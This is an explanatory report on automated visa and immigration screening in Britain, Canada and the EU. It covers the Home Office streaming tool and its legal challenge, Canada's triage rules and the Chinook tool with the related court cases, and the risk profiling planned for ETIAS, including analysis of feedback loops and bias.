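The colour determined how long an officer could spend on an application. The table gives Croydon's daily targets for visit visas and its decisions in January and February 2017, both from Bolt. The minutes are rough estimates based on a working day of seven and a half hours.

| | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions expected per officer per day | 75 | 35 | 25 |
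| Time for each decision | 6 minutes | 13 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Applications decided | 13,560 | 3,662 | 6,421 |
| Share refused | 3.64% | 18.92% | 51.41% |

Amber and red applications also got more checks, such as a phone call to the applicant's employer or an interview with the person they planned to visit. Officers sometimes worked much faster than the targets required. At one point in late 2016, officers in Istanbul averaged 137 decisions each per day, or just over three minutes per decision.

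Managers had to review decisions that went against the colour rating, such as a green refusal or a red approval. An officer who approved a red application therefore had to justify the decision to a manager, while one who refused it could move on to the next application. Officers in Croydon made more than 3,600 decisions against the rating in those two months, and only five managers were available to check them. The reviews could catch some officers who went against the rating for bad reasons, but they were not designed to catch poor decisions that matched it. Refused visitors had little chance of exposing such mistakes, because the Home Office did not let them ask for an administrative review, its internal procedure for correcting errors.

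Officers refused red applications about 14 times as often as green ones. This could mean that the tool was good at finding weak applications, as the Home Office would say, or that officers became more suspicious when they saw a red rating. Hiding the colour from officers for a random sample of applications would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but no such test seems to have been published.

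The other evidence is mixed. Officers approved almost half of the red visit applications, so red did not mean automatic refusal. Among people applying to settle in Britain, staff in Croydon approved 72% of the reds and 62.5% of the ambers, although reds should have had the lower approval rate if the colours predicted refusal. But when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to defend them by pointing to the rating. Bolt warned that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool". He was especially worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and discount the rest.

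By 2019, Bolt was confident that officers were not refusing red applications automatically. He was less sure that they were considering each green application on its merits. Croydon was approving 99.5% of those. His successor's report, *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023), quotes a Home Office manager who had worked with the system as saying that "under the old system, red was refuse and green was issue". The figures show that this was an exaggeration, at least for red applications.

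### The case against the tool

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, asked for judicial review of the tool in June 2020, with support from Foxglove, a non-profit that brings legal cases about technology. In its *papers filed for judicial review of the Home Office’s visa algorithm*, Foxglove complained that people from rich white countries got "Speedy Boarding" while poorer people of colour went to the back of the queue.

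JCWI's first argument was that the tool directly discriminated by race, in breach of sections 13 and 29 of the Equality Act 2010, as its barristers explain in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). The Act's definition of race includes nationality. It forbids public bodies to treat people less favourably because of their nationality, and they generally cannot justify such treatment by showing that it was useful.

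The Act makes an exception for immigration by letting a minister authorise officials to differentiate by nationality. A ministerial authorisation was in force while the Home Office used the tool, and it permitted a "more rigorous examination" of applications from listed nationalities. This arguably covered the colours if they only determined how closely officers examined an application. JCWI and Foxglove argued that the colours also influenced the decision, which would have gone beyond what the minister had allowed.

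The claimants argued that the tool encouraged confirmation bias, because a red rating led officers to give more weight to evidence against an applicant. They pointed to the gap in success rates and Bolt's first report. UK Human Rights Blog's summary slightly overstates both. It reports that Bolt found the tool had become a de facto decision-maker, when he had warned only of a risk that it could. It also compares the 99.5% approval rate for green applicants in 2019 with the 48.59% rate for red applicants in 2017. In the same two months of 2017, the rates were 96.36% and 48.59%, still a very large gap.

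It is hard to scrutinise an application more closely without affecting its outcome. An officer who spends 18 minutes on an application will find more reasons to refuse it than one who spends six, even without any bias. This helps the claimants, because it means the colour rating affected applicants' chances. But the government can reply that more refusals are to be expected among some nationalities if the law permits examining them more closely.

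The second argument was irrationality, a ground on which English courts can strike down decisions that no reasonable authority would make. A nationality could be listed if it had a high number of "adverse events", which included refused visas as well as overstaying and unauthorised work. The claimants argued that counting refusals created a feedback loop. Foxglove also argued that the Home Office had not carried out the required data protection impact assessment.

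### The feedback loop in numbers

An invented example shows how such a loop can turn a chance difference into a permanent one. Suppose nationalities A and B each send 1,000 applications a year, and exactly 10% of each group's applications merit refusal. The software rates a nationality red if officers refused more than 12% of its applications the year before, and green otherwise. Officers refuse 20% of red applications and 8% of green ones. In the year before the software is introduced, officers happen to refuse 13% of applications from A and 11% from B.

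| Year | Nationality A | Nationality B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 13% refused | 11% refused |
| 1 | Red, 20% refused | Green, 8% refused |
| 2 | Red, 20% refused | Green, 8% refused |
| Every later year | Red, 20% refused | Green, 8% refused |

The gap grows from two percentage points to 12 in the first year and stays there. A would need a refusal rate of 12% or less to become green, but officers applying red scrutiny refuse 20% every year. B stays green because officers applying green scrutiny refuse only 8%. Each year officers refuse at least 100 people from A who deserved a visa and approve at least 20 from B who did not. After five years A has 1,000 refusals and B has 400, so an analyst who saw only these totals would think A was two and a half times as risky.

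If the starting figures had been the other way round, B would be the red nationality for ever. This happens whenever the threshold lies between the two refusal rates:

green refusal rate < threshold < red refusal rate

Here that is 8% < 12% < 20%. A might stay red even if its applications improved. If only 5% of them merited refusal and red scrutiny still added ten points, officers would refuse 15%, which is still above 12%.

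The extra refusals may be correct, because a closer look can find forged bank statements that a quick look misses. If so, officers are also missing forgeries among the green applications, and the comparison between the two nationalities is still unfair. To break the loop, the Home Office would need data that did not depend on the colour, such as decisions on a random sample of applications from both nationalities that officers had examined equally closely.

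The real tool was more complicated than this, because refusals were only one kind of adverse event and nationality was only one input. Without the list and the data behind it, outsiders cannot tell whether any country was stuck with a red rating. JCWI had identified a serious flaw in the design but could not measure how much harm it did.

### A suspension without a ruling

The government gave way before a hearing. On 3 August 2020 its lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool from 7 August, "pending a redesign of the process". Trendall (2020) reports in *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* that the lawyers promised to consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, but said the redesign did not mean the home secretary accepted the allegations. They also said the Home Office had already stopped using the tool for many types of application,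 leaving mainly visit visas and a few smaller routes. They added that the pandemic had made this a convenient time for a redesign because so few people were applying.

JCWI's legal policy director called the result "the UK's first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system", as quoted in EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*. The claimants succeeded without a court ruling, so no judge decided whether the tool discriminated unlawfully, whether the feedback loop was irrational, or how far the ministerial authorisation went. The case therefore set no precedent and did not prevent the Home Office from using nationality again.

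### Nationality returns

The first replacement left nationality out of the sorting. According to Neal, staff checked by hand whether the applicant had recently travelled to or lived in certain European countries, whether the trip would cost no more than 10% of their yearly income, whether they or their sponsor had been in work for two years, and whether they would stay for less than a month. Applications that met at least three of these four conditions were "non-complex" and went to a junior officer. The rest were "complex" and went to a more senior one. These tests still favour people from rich countries, who are more likely to have travelled in Europe and can more easily afford the trip, but someone from a poor country can pass them.

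In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination, under a new ministerial authorisation. The following month it introduced the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), a database that partly automates the sorting of applications. CARS compares them with risk profiles, which combine nationality with details such as the applicant's age or place of application. One profile covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visit at a particular centre. Its justification was that about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa.

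The Home Office chooses nationalities for the new list by the number of their citizens who claim asylum in Britain, or by refusals for deception, such as submitting false documents. This is an improvement on counting all refusals, because a false document is a more objective reason than an officer's doubts. But nationalities that get more checks will probably have more recorded deception, because officers find more false documents where they check more often. In Croydon, for example, extra checks on applications selected by CARS led staff to 80 to 100 forgeries in one week, which is also good evidence that the checks work.

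Neal concluded that CARS appeared to comply with equality law, and found no sign in 81 of 100 sampled applications that the sorting had influenced the decision. In the other 19, officers had noted that they took the result into account, though staff described this note as standard wording. However, staff at one centre had to refer every first-time traveller from Africa to a senior caseworker, and inspectors could not establish a legal basis for this. The "complex" label also means a longer wait for the same fee. Of the applications received worldwide on 1 November 2022, officers decided 92% of the non-complex ones within 15 working days, but only 50% of the complex ones.

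CARS has since grown. By mid-2025 it had more than 200 secret risk profiles for visit visas, according to *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026). Over the previous 18 months it had labelled 896,185 visit applications complex, about one in five. The profiles do not use data on overstaying, because the Home Office does not consider its own figures reliable enough. The Home Office maintains that CARS only routes applications and does not decide them. Tuckett accepts that this saves effort but notes that "the routing does affect the level of scrutiny an application receives". Ministers can authorise extra scrutiny by nationality. The central question in JCWI's case was whether the rating also influenced the decision.

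An internal warning about the Dutch foreign ministry's visa profiling achieved less than JCWI's lawsuit did. In 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *NRC* revealed that the ministry's data protection officer had advised it in 2022 to stop profiling applicants by nationality and sex. Such advice is not binding, and the ministry was still using the system when the story appeared.

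### IPIC: recommending people for enforcement

The Home Office also uses software on people already in Britain. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends which migrants officials should act on and what action they should take. It has been in use since 2019–20, and the government says it makes the work more efficient by helping caseworkers set priorities, according to Eastern Eye (2024).

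Most of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom-of-information requests. Training materials mention recommendations on deportation, bail conditions and the residence scheme for EU citizens. The software uses data on people's health, their time in detention and the movements of those who wear GPS tags. PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms* reports that the software also covers decisions on detention and denial of services.

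Privacy International also reports that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. This is the group's own reading, but it is based on the Home Office's internal documents, so it is probably right about how the system was set up. It is less clear how officials respond, because no figures seem to be public on how often they reject recommendations. Asking for reasons is sensible because it discourages officials from overruling the software on a whim, but it also means an official with a backlog can save time by agreeing, even when the recommendation is to deport someone. Requiring a short explanation either way would remove that incentive.

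Migrants can't easily catch mistakes because the Home Office does not tell them that IPIC has processed their data, according to Privacy International. The Home Office has refused to release a full list of the decisions that IPIC covers, arguing that people would use it to game the system. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, ruled on one information request that the Home Office could withhold the passages it had blacked out. Privacy International filed a complaint with the ICO in August 2025, arguing that IPIC and a second tool, which helps officials review electronic tags, breach data protection law. Computer Weekly reported that the complaint could lead to a ban on using the software in this way.

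## Canada's visa triage: automated approvals and officers' refusals

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses software to identify easy applications and approve them on some points, whereas Britain's streaming tool flagged applications that looked risky. Only an officer can refuse an application. Since 2018, many IRCC officers have also used Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that helps them read files faster and draft refusals. Critics and litigants often confuse Chinook with the software that approves applications.

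### How the rules sort visitor visas

In 2017 senior managers approved a plan to have AI models generate "if-then" rules for handling the growing number of visitor visa applications, according to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The models look for patterns in officers' past decisions, an approach the department calls advanced analytics. Officers help develop the rules, which stay fixed once in use. The department started in 2018 with online applications from China and India, and in January 2022 it updated those two models and added a third for all other countries, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister.

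The rules first separate routine applications from the rest. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. The software approves the eligibility of some routine applicants, meaning that they meet the visa's conditions, such as being likely to leave on time. An officer still checks their admissibility, including criminal records and security, and makes the final decision. The software groups all the other applications by complexity, and officers then assess them in full.

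The department has since extended the method to other applications, including those from spouses. It says this automation has assessed more than 7 million applications.

### What Chinook does

The department's own staff built Chinook, which runs on Microsoft Excel. Officers used to click through many slow-loading screens in the main case system. Chinook puts the same information, such as an applicant's age and marital status, into columns in one window. IRCC's *Processing aids* reports that Chinook increases the number of applications processed by up to 35%, depending on the office. A 35% increase means the average time per application falls by about a quarter.

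Chinook also helps officers write refusals. An officer selects the grounds, and the tool fills in template language, according to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022). The officer can then adapt the text to the applicant. This saves typing, but it also lets an officer produce a complete set of reasons without writing a sentence about the applicant.

The department insists that Chinook contains no AI and makes no recommendations. That seems to be true, but Chinook displays notes from the analytics tools, for example that an applicant is a minor or has other applications open. It can also show risk indicators, some of which come from a third system.

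That system, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, dates from 2023 and uses machine learning to find patterns in past cases of confirmed fraud and similar abuse. The department then looks for new applications that fit those patterns. According to expert evidence that the Federal Court (2024) summarised in *Mehrara*, the patterns can also concern people who might claim asylum. A match goes to an officer in a separate risk unit, who decides whether to investigate, and the officer handling the application sees only the result of that investigation. The department describes this as a two-step human in the loop. This is a sensible precaution, but Canada is still using automation for more than speeding up approvals.

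### The Directive and its impact assessments

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making has set rules for such systems since 2019. A department must fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it uses software to make or recommend decisions about people. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties. The directive requires a human to make the final decision only at the top two levels.

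IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists seven published assessments and puts both the visitor visa triage and the first tool for spouses at level 2. The department leaves refusals to officers, so it does more than the Directive requires at that level. The table draws on that reply and on IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

| Tool | What it automates | Source of the rules | Impact assessment |
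|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor visas from abroad | Sorting, and approval of eligibility | Officers and analytics | Published, level 2 |
| Spouses already in Canada | Approval of eligibility | Officers and analytics | Published, level 2 |
| Electronic travel authorisation | Final approval of some applications | Officers | Not required, because the tool came first |
| Study permits | Assigning files to officers | Officers | Not required |
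| Chinook | Displaying files | None | In progress |

The algorithmic impact assessments show that a system exists, what it is for and how IRCC scored its risks. The Home Office published less about its streaming tool. But IRCC scores its own systems, and the form does not require it to publish their rules or error rates. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), on work permits inside Canada, gives the respondent's name as "Various Stakeholders at IRCC".

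Outside review has been limited as well. The department published a 2018 review by the National Research Council, a government science agency, with the visitor visa assessment. The council wrote it before the Directive existed, when the analytics were still a pilot. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the public record of the project, acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in the Directive. The department nevertheless extended the system worldwide in 2022.

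### Can automatic approval harm anyone?

The department's main defence is that its tools never refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. If the rules do not approve an applicant, an officer assesses the application individually, as officers did for everyone before 2018. Officers also have more time for these applications if they spend less on routine ones.

But the applications that remain are, on average, weaker. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 applications merit refusal, and that the software correctly approves 400 of the others. Officers then assess 600 applications, of which 200 merit refusal. The share has risen from one in five to one in three, although no applicant has changed. If *r* is the share of all applications that merit refusal and *a* is the share that the software approves without error, the new share is:

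*r* / (1 − *a*) = 0.20 / (1 − 0.40) = 0.33

An officer who sees weak applications more often may start to read a thin bank statement less generously. The officer can also tell which applicants the software did not approve, because it has already settled eligibility for those it did. The department recognises this risk and trains officers not to treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse. Training may not be enough, since the lack of approval is in fact some evidence, though weak, against an applicant.

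The department could measure this by comparing refusal rates for similar non-routine applications from the newly covered countries before and after the 2022 expansion. It does not seem to have published such a comparison.

Because the rules are trained on past visa decisions, they can inherit officers' biases and classify fewer applicants from countries that officers used to distrust as "routine". Treating a past approval as a sign of a routine case has the same effect, because people whom officers wrongly refused lack that approval. The feedback loop is milder than in Britain's tool, since a Canadian applicant who is not approved automatically can still get a visa from an officer, and that approval may help the next time. Even so, equally deserving groups could face different waits and levels of scrutiny.

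The department says it has reviewed its eligibility rules extensively for bias. It can compare results by nationality, but it does not record applicants' ethnicity, according to a government reply on openparliament.ca. It therefore cannot directly check whether refusals differ between ethnic groups from the same country.

### Faster processing and more refusals

Study permit refusals rose sharply after the department introduced Chinook. Immigration News Canada (2023) reports refusal rates of 34% in 2018, 40% in 2019 and 53% in 2020. For applicants from India, the rate rose from 34% to 57% over the same period. In early 2022, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration examined the department's analytics tools as part of a wider inquiry, published as *Differential Treatment in Recruitment and Acceptance Rates of Foreign Students*. Its concerns included the treatment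 of French-speaking students from Africa.

The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that Chinook caused the rise. The pandemic also disrupted travel and study in 2020, and the mix of applicants may have changed. The visitor visa analytics are an unlikely cause, because the department lists no automatic approvals for new study permits. The 35% figure doesn't establish the cause either, because it measures the number of decisions officers make, not their quality. Refusal rates from each office before and after it adopted Chinook would be better evidence.

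### Why challenges to Chinook fail

The department was the first to ask the courts to rule on Chinook. An officer at Canada's consulate in Shanghai had refused a study permit to Abigail Ocran, a woman from Ghana with a place on a business course in Calgary. Ocran challenged the officer's reasoning and complained that she had no chance to respond. The minister's lawyers asked the court to decide whether court records were incomplete because the department did not keep Chinook's spreadsheets. The Federal Court (2022) declined to decide that question because the parties did not dispute the record, and it upheld the refusal on ordinary grounds.

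*Canada Study Permit Litigation* (Christian, 2022) describes *Ocran* as a test case in which the department sought judicial approval for Chinook but did not get it. The case also brought the tool publicity. An official's affidavit described how staff had built it, and The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications* quotes a lawyer who was shocked to learn that it existed.

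The leading judgment came a year later, in *Haghshenas* (2023). An officer had refused the applicant a work permit, and the applicant argued that the decision rested on artificial intelligence in the form of Chinook. Karas and Asadi (2026) explain in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* that Justice Brown found that an officer had made the decision, and held that the use of AI did not determine whether it was reasonable. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant objected that Chinook let officers work too fast. The court replied that he had not shown that the tool made the officer overlook anything important.

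This approach follows from how judicial review works in Canada. Under *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court judgment, a court asks whether the official's reasons justify the decision in light of the evidence and the law. Judges also presume that an officer has considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise. The court therefore overturns a refusal if the reasons ignore something important, and the software the officer used does not affect whether the reasons are adequate.

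Some applicants have had refusals overturned because of flaws in the officer's reasons. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook. The court accepted that standard wording can be adequate but overturned the refusal because the reasoning was illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), it overturned another because the officer had not responded to the applicant's detailed study plan. The judge noted that a decision may be unreasonable if Chinook shows an officer only part of the application, but did not find that this had happened.

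The approach faced its hardest test in *Mehrara*. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, wanted to take a management degree in Canada so that she could run a production business. The officer saw no logical progression in the plan and doubted that she would go home, partly because her child was coming with her. Her lawyers filed a 1,105-page affidavit about the technology from Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who researches it. The court overturned the refusal because the officer had not engaged with Mehrara's evidence, but it rejected the complaints about Chinook. The file contained no risk indicators, and the officer testified that she did not know what they were.

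Every day, the department deletes all the material that its processing technology generates, so Mehrara's lawyers had seen no point in asking for it. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes another case in which the court wanted "clear evidence" of Chinook's effect, and the tool's spreadsheets might have provided it. Justice Battista wrote in *Mehrara* that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the missing material could matter in other cases, particularly where a file has risk indicators.

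No judgment of 2025 or 2026 appears to have gone further. In *Dhaliwal* (2025), the Federal Court upheld a short, standardised refusal because the applicant had sent no evidence of family ties outside Canada. It added that a failure to weigh evidence is a question of reasonableness whether or not an officer used AI. *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* (Yazdani, 2026) reports that in *Kamyab* (2026) the court rejected a claim of "mass refusal" of entrepreneurs' work permits. Karas and Asadi's July 2026 review reports no case that departs from the earlier ones.

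The test is fair to an applicant with good evidence and a careless officer, but it is poorly suited to finding patterns because each judge reviews one refusal. A tool could make officers slightly harsher across thousands of files while the reasons in each file still looked acceptable. None of these judgments examined the rules behind automatic approvals. An applicant who is not approved automatically and is then refused can challenge only the officer's refusal.

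### Generative AI and the 2026 strategy

In February 2026, the department refused an application from Kémy Adé, who has a doctorate in the immunology of ageing and works in Canada as a health scientist. It described her work as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, and decided that this did not match the experience she had claimed. The refusal letter disclosed that generative AI had supported the processing, according to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, which quotes the Toronto Star. The letter also said that an officer had verified the generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that Adé's lawyer asked how any human being could have read the description and believed it. The officer's check missed the error, whether AI or a person introduced it.

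The minister's briefing note from the same month says the department does not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications", but the note also lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies in use. These statements are hard to reconcile if officers rely on the summaries when they decide applications.

The department also published its first AI strategy that month (Moosapeta and Shank, 2026, *Canada’s immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy*). The strategy rules out opaque models for decisions on applications, and autonomous systems that can refuse people. In it, the department promises to check all AI-generated information used in administrative processes against reliable sources, which should have prevented an error like the one in Adé's letter. The department is also testing software to detect forged documents and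 other signs of fraud, with staff investigating whatever it flags.

The strategy sorts uses of AI by risk and puts triaging applications and creating summaries in the lowest category, as everyday administrative tasks that are "not part of the decision-making process". Adé's case is a reason to doubt that classification, since an officer who relies on a false summary can wrongly refuse an applicant.

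## ETIAS: Europe's planned risk screening of visa-free travellers

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen people who need no visa for a short trip to Europe, including Britons, Americans, Canadians and Australians. Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* explains that they will fill in an online form and pay €20 before travelling to any of 30 countries. ETIAS resembles Canada's visitor visa triage because software will approve most applications and only an official will be able to refuse one. But it may treat nationality as a risk indicator, as Britain's streaming tool did. The EU adopted the law behind ETIAS, Regulation 2018/1240, in 2018, but applications have not yet opened.

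### From the form to a decision

The form asks for the applicant's name, date and place of birth, parents' first names, passport details, home address, education, type of job and first country of stay. It also asks about convictions for serious crimes, stays in war zones and past orders to leave a country.

The central computer system compares the answers with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, which can reveal, for example, a passport reported stolen, an entry ban or an overstay on an earlier trip. The system also checks a watchlist for "identifying connections" between applicants and people suspected of terrorism or other crimes, according to *Development of EU border police watchlist is progressing well* by Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe. Finally, the system applies the ETIAS screening rules to find applicants who fit a risk profile.

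If none of these checks produces a match, the system issues the authorisation and no official looks at the application. The European Commission expects most applications to take minutes. The authorisation lasts for three years, or until the passport expires.

If something matches, staff at the ETIAS Central Unit, which is part of Frontex, first check whether the match is real. They can clear someone who only shares a name with a suspect. They pass real or doubtful matches to a participating country's national unit, whose officials decide. The decision can take up to 14 days if the officials need more information, and up to 30 if they want an interview.

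### What the screening rules may use

Article 33 of the regulation defines the ETIAS screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". The algorithm compares each application with risk indicators for security, illegal immigration and epidemics. The article limits what an indicator may contain.

| | Personal details |
|---|---|
| Permitted | Age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education, job group |
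| Permitted only with other details | Sex, age |
| Banned, along with any information that reveals them | Race, colour, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, disability, sexual orientation, birth, property, religious or philosophical beliefs, political or other opinions, union membership, belonging to a national minority |

However, officials can often infer the banned traits from the permitted details. Nationality and city tend to correlate with ethnic origin and language, and education and job with social origin and property. The article also explicitly bans indicators based only on sex or age, but has no such explicit ban for nationality. It does require "a combination of data", so nationality alone is probably not enough, but nationality plus a wide age range might be.

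The Commission defines the risks in general terms, then specifies them in a separate legal act and reviews the specific risks at least every six months. Frontex's ETIAS Central Unit turns these into indicators after consulting the ETIAS Screening Board, on which the national units, Europol and Frontex sit. The indicators will also be used to profile visa applicants, according to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*.

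The Commission must base its definitions on certain kinds of evidence. It can use statistics showing that a group of travellers has an "abnormal" rate of overstaying, refusals at the border or refused ETIAS applications. It can also use correlations between answers on the form and what happened later, information from national governments, and data on disease outbreaks.

Overstaying is by far the best of these measures for immigration risk, because it records what travellers did rather than what officials decided. Using refusals risks creating the feedback loop that campaigners found in Britain's streaming tool. The Entry/Exit System, the EU's new register of border crossings, had already recorded more than 50,000 refusals of entry by August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026).

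### An applicant who fits the profile

Nobody outside the EU institutions knows what the indicators will be, so this example is invented. Ana is 24, finished secondary school and works as a waitress in a visa-free country. She wants to spend two weeks with a cousin in Spain. The Central Unit has written an indicator for people of her nationality aged 18 to 30 who live in her city and work in catering, because 6% of them overstay, compared with 2% of all visa-free visitors.

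Ana is not in any database or on any watchlist, but her form matches the indicator. Staff at the Central Unit check the match and confirm it, because she is 24 and a waitress. This check works well for stolen passports and shared names, where a mistake means the system has the wrong person. It cannot help Ana, because it does not test the doubtful assumption that her age, job and home town predict anything about her.

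Her application therefore goes to Spain's national unit. An official asks for a letter from her employer and proof that she can pay for the trip, and may call her for an interview. Under the regulation, the official cannot refuse her simply because she matched, and has to assess the risk she herself presents. The official should approve her if the letter is convincing. As with lie detectors at the border, most people the software flags will be innocent. In this example, 94 of every 100 would have gone home on time.

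If the official is not convinced and refuses the application, Ana receives a notice explaining how to appeal in Spain and giving the legal ground for the refusal, which is that she presents a risk of illegal immigration. The notice does not have to mention that an indicator flagged her. The refusal is also counted in the statistics on refused applications, which the Commission may use when it next reviews the risks.

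### The ruling on airline passengers

The main legal standard for such profiling comes from a case about airline passengers. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law on passenger records, the booking data that airlines send to the authorities before a flight. The Belgian court referred ten questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In June 2022, the Court of Justice upheld the EU directive on passenger records but interpreted it narrowly (*Ligue des droits humains*, 2022).

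The directive lets police units compare passengers with criteria set in advance. The Court held that these criteria must single out people whom the authorities could reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime. They must take account of circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as against, and must not disadvantage people of a particular ethnicity, for example, even if the wording is neutral. The authorities must also review the criteria regularly, and a person must examine each match before anyone acts on it. The judges knew that human reviewers had rejected at least five of every six matches in 2018 and 2019.

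The Court excluded self-learning systems for two reasons. First, the criteria must be set in advance, and these systems can change their criteria, or the weight they give them, without human intervention or review. Second, such software is often so opaque that nobody can tell why it flagged a passenger, which could prevent the passenger from challenging the result effectively in court.

The judgment also allows the authorities to withhold the criteria from passengers while handling their case, but passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work so that they can decide whether to sue. If a passenger sues, the court must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, and so must the passenger unless this would threaten state security. The Belgian Constitutional Court's *Judgment 131/2023* (2023) then annulled part of the passenger-data law and upheld the rest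 on condition that the authorities interpret it in a certain way.

ETIAS has its own regulation, so this ruling does not automatically apply to it. But the Court based its conditions on the EU Charter's rights to privacy, data protection and a remedy, which also protect visitors. The Court accepted passenger profiling as a way to fight terrorism and serious crime, whereas ETIAS also profiles people to find likely overstayers, which makes it harder to justify in this respect. A defender of ETIAS could answer that passenger screening covers EU citizens exercising their right to move freely, while foreigners have no general right to enter the EU and know they are applying for permission.

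### Where critics think ETIAS falls short

One complaint is that the regulation gives too much discretion to the Commission and Frontex. It lists the kinds of data an indicator may contain but sets no figure for an "abnormal" rate of overstaying. Frontex could write an indicator for a group that overstays five times as often as other visitors, or only slightly more often. Article 33 requires indicators to be "targeted and proportionate", and a court could review them against that standard, but only if it can see them.

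Proxies for ethnicity are a more concrete problem. The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, which advises the EU on the screening rules, gave the example of Detroit in a note on discrimination. About 80% of the city's residents are African American, so an indicator that included it would mostly affect Black travellers, even though the form never asks about race.

Statewatch reports that the note treats nationality and place of residence as prohibited indicators. This goes further than the regulation, which expressly permits both. The note and the regulation can be reconciled if officials may use these details in general, but not in a combination that in practice picks out an ethnic group. The Court's ruling on passengers supports this reading, since the Court considered the effect of the criteria as well as their wording. Someone would still have to measure that effect, and the form collects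 no data on ethnicity.

Critics also worry about AI. According to Statewatch, the agency that builds the EU's border databases, eu-LISA, has announced that ETIAS may use it, and an eu-LISA report suggests that AI tools alone could label an applicant a risk. Niovi Vavoula, an academic who studies these databases, warns that "all options are open". The AI Act may offer little protection at first, because EU databases running before 2 August 2027 have until at least the end of 2030 to comply.

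As written, the screening rules are not self-learning. Staff at the Central Unit must define each indicator, register it in the system and revise or delete it themselves. Software that searched millions of old applications for combinations that predict overstaying, and proposed them to staff for approval, would be a harder case. Human approval would meet the Court's first objection, since the software could not change the criteria by itself, but the objection about opacity would remain if staff approved a combination without knowing why it predicted overstaying.

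### What the safeguards can catch

The strongest reply to these criticisms is that a national official reviews every match. The official can read Ana's letter, telephone her employer and approve her, and the regulation forbids automatic refusals. Unlike the managers' reviews in Britain's colour-rating system, the regulation does not reward officials for going along with a match.

The reviewers will still need time and information about each applicant. An official who knows only that Ana belongs to a group with a high rate of overstaying has to judge her intentions without knowing anything specific to her, and automation bias could make a refusal more likely. Each of the 30 countries will also have its own national unit, so officials could judge two applicants who match the same indicator very differently.

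The Guidance Board's members are experts from Frontex's fundamental rights office, a forum of outside organisations that advises Frontex, the EU's two data protection bodies and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). In April 2026 they discussed how to evaluate the screening rules before and after they come into use. But Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board* shows that the Guidance Board can only make recommendations to the Screening Board, which may ask its opinion on indicators. The Screening Board itself only advises the Central Unit, so neither board can stop an indicator that Frontex wants to use.

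Refused applicants have the right to appeal in the country that refused them, under that country's law. They should also get access to the information in their application file, according to a summary of the law on Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. It is unclear whether the file will show which indicator they matched. If it doesn't, Ana could dispute how the official read her letter but not the indicator that led to the questions.

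Cost is likely to matter just as much. Few people will hire a lawyer in a foreign country to save a two-week holiday, and those who do appeal may get a decision long after the trip was due. The right to appeal matters more to someone with family or business in Europe, and one determined applicant could bring a risk indicator before a judge for the first time.

### A second case from Belgium

In October 2024 the Ligue des droits humains also asked Belgium's constitutional court to annul the law that sets up the country's ETIAS national unit. According to the Cour constitutionnelle's *Arrêt n° 162/2025* (2025), the group argued that the EU regulation fails to define the risks it is supposed to combat, that ETIAS requires more data from travellers than a visa application does, and that AI screening would leave them unable to learn the criteria. The government replied that most of these complaints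 concerned the regulation, which a Belgian court cannot review.

The ETIAS regulation defines a security risk as a threat to "public policy, internal security or international relations" in any member state. A Belgian court has asked the Court of Justice a single question, whether this definition is precise enough, given that data protection law requires a specified purpose for using personal data (Official Journal, *Case C-846/25, Ligue des droits humains*, 2026).

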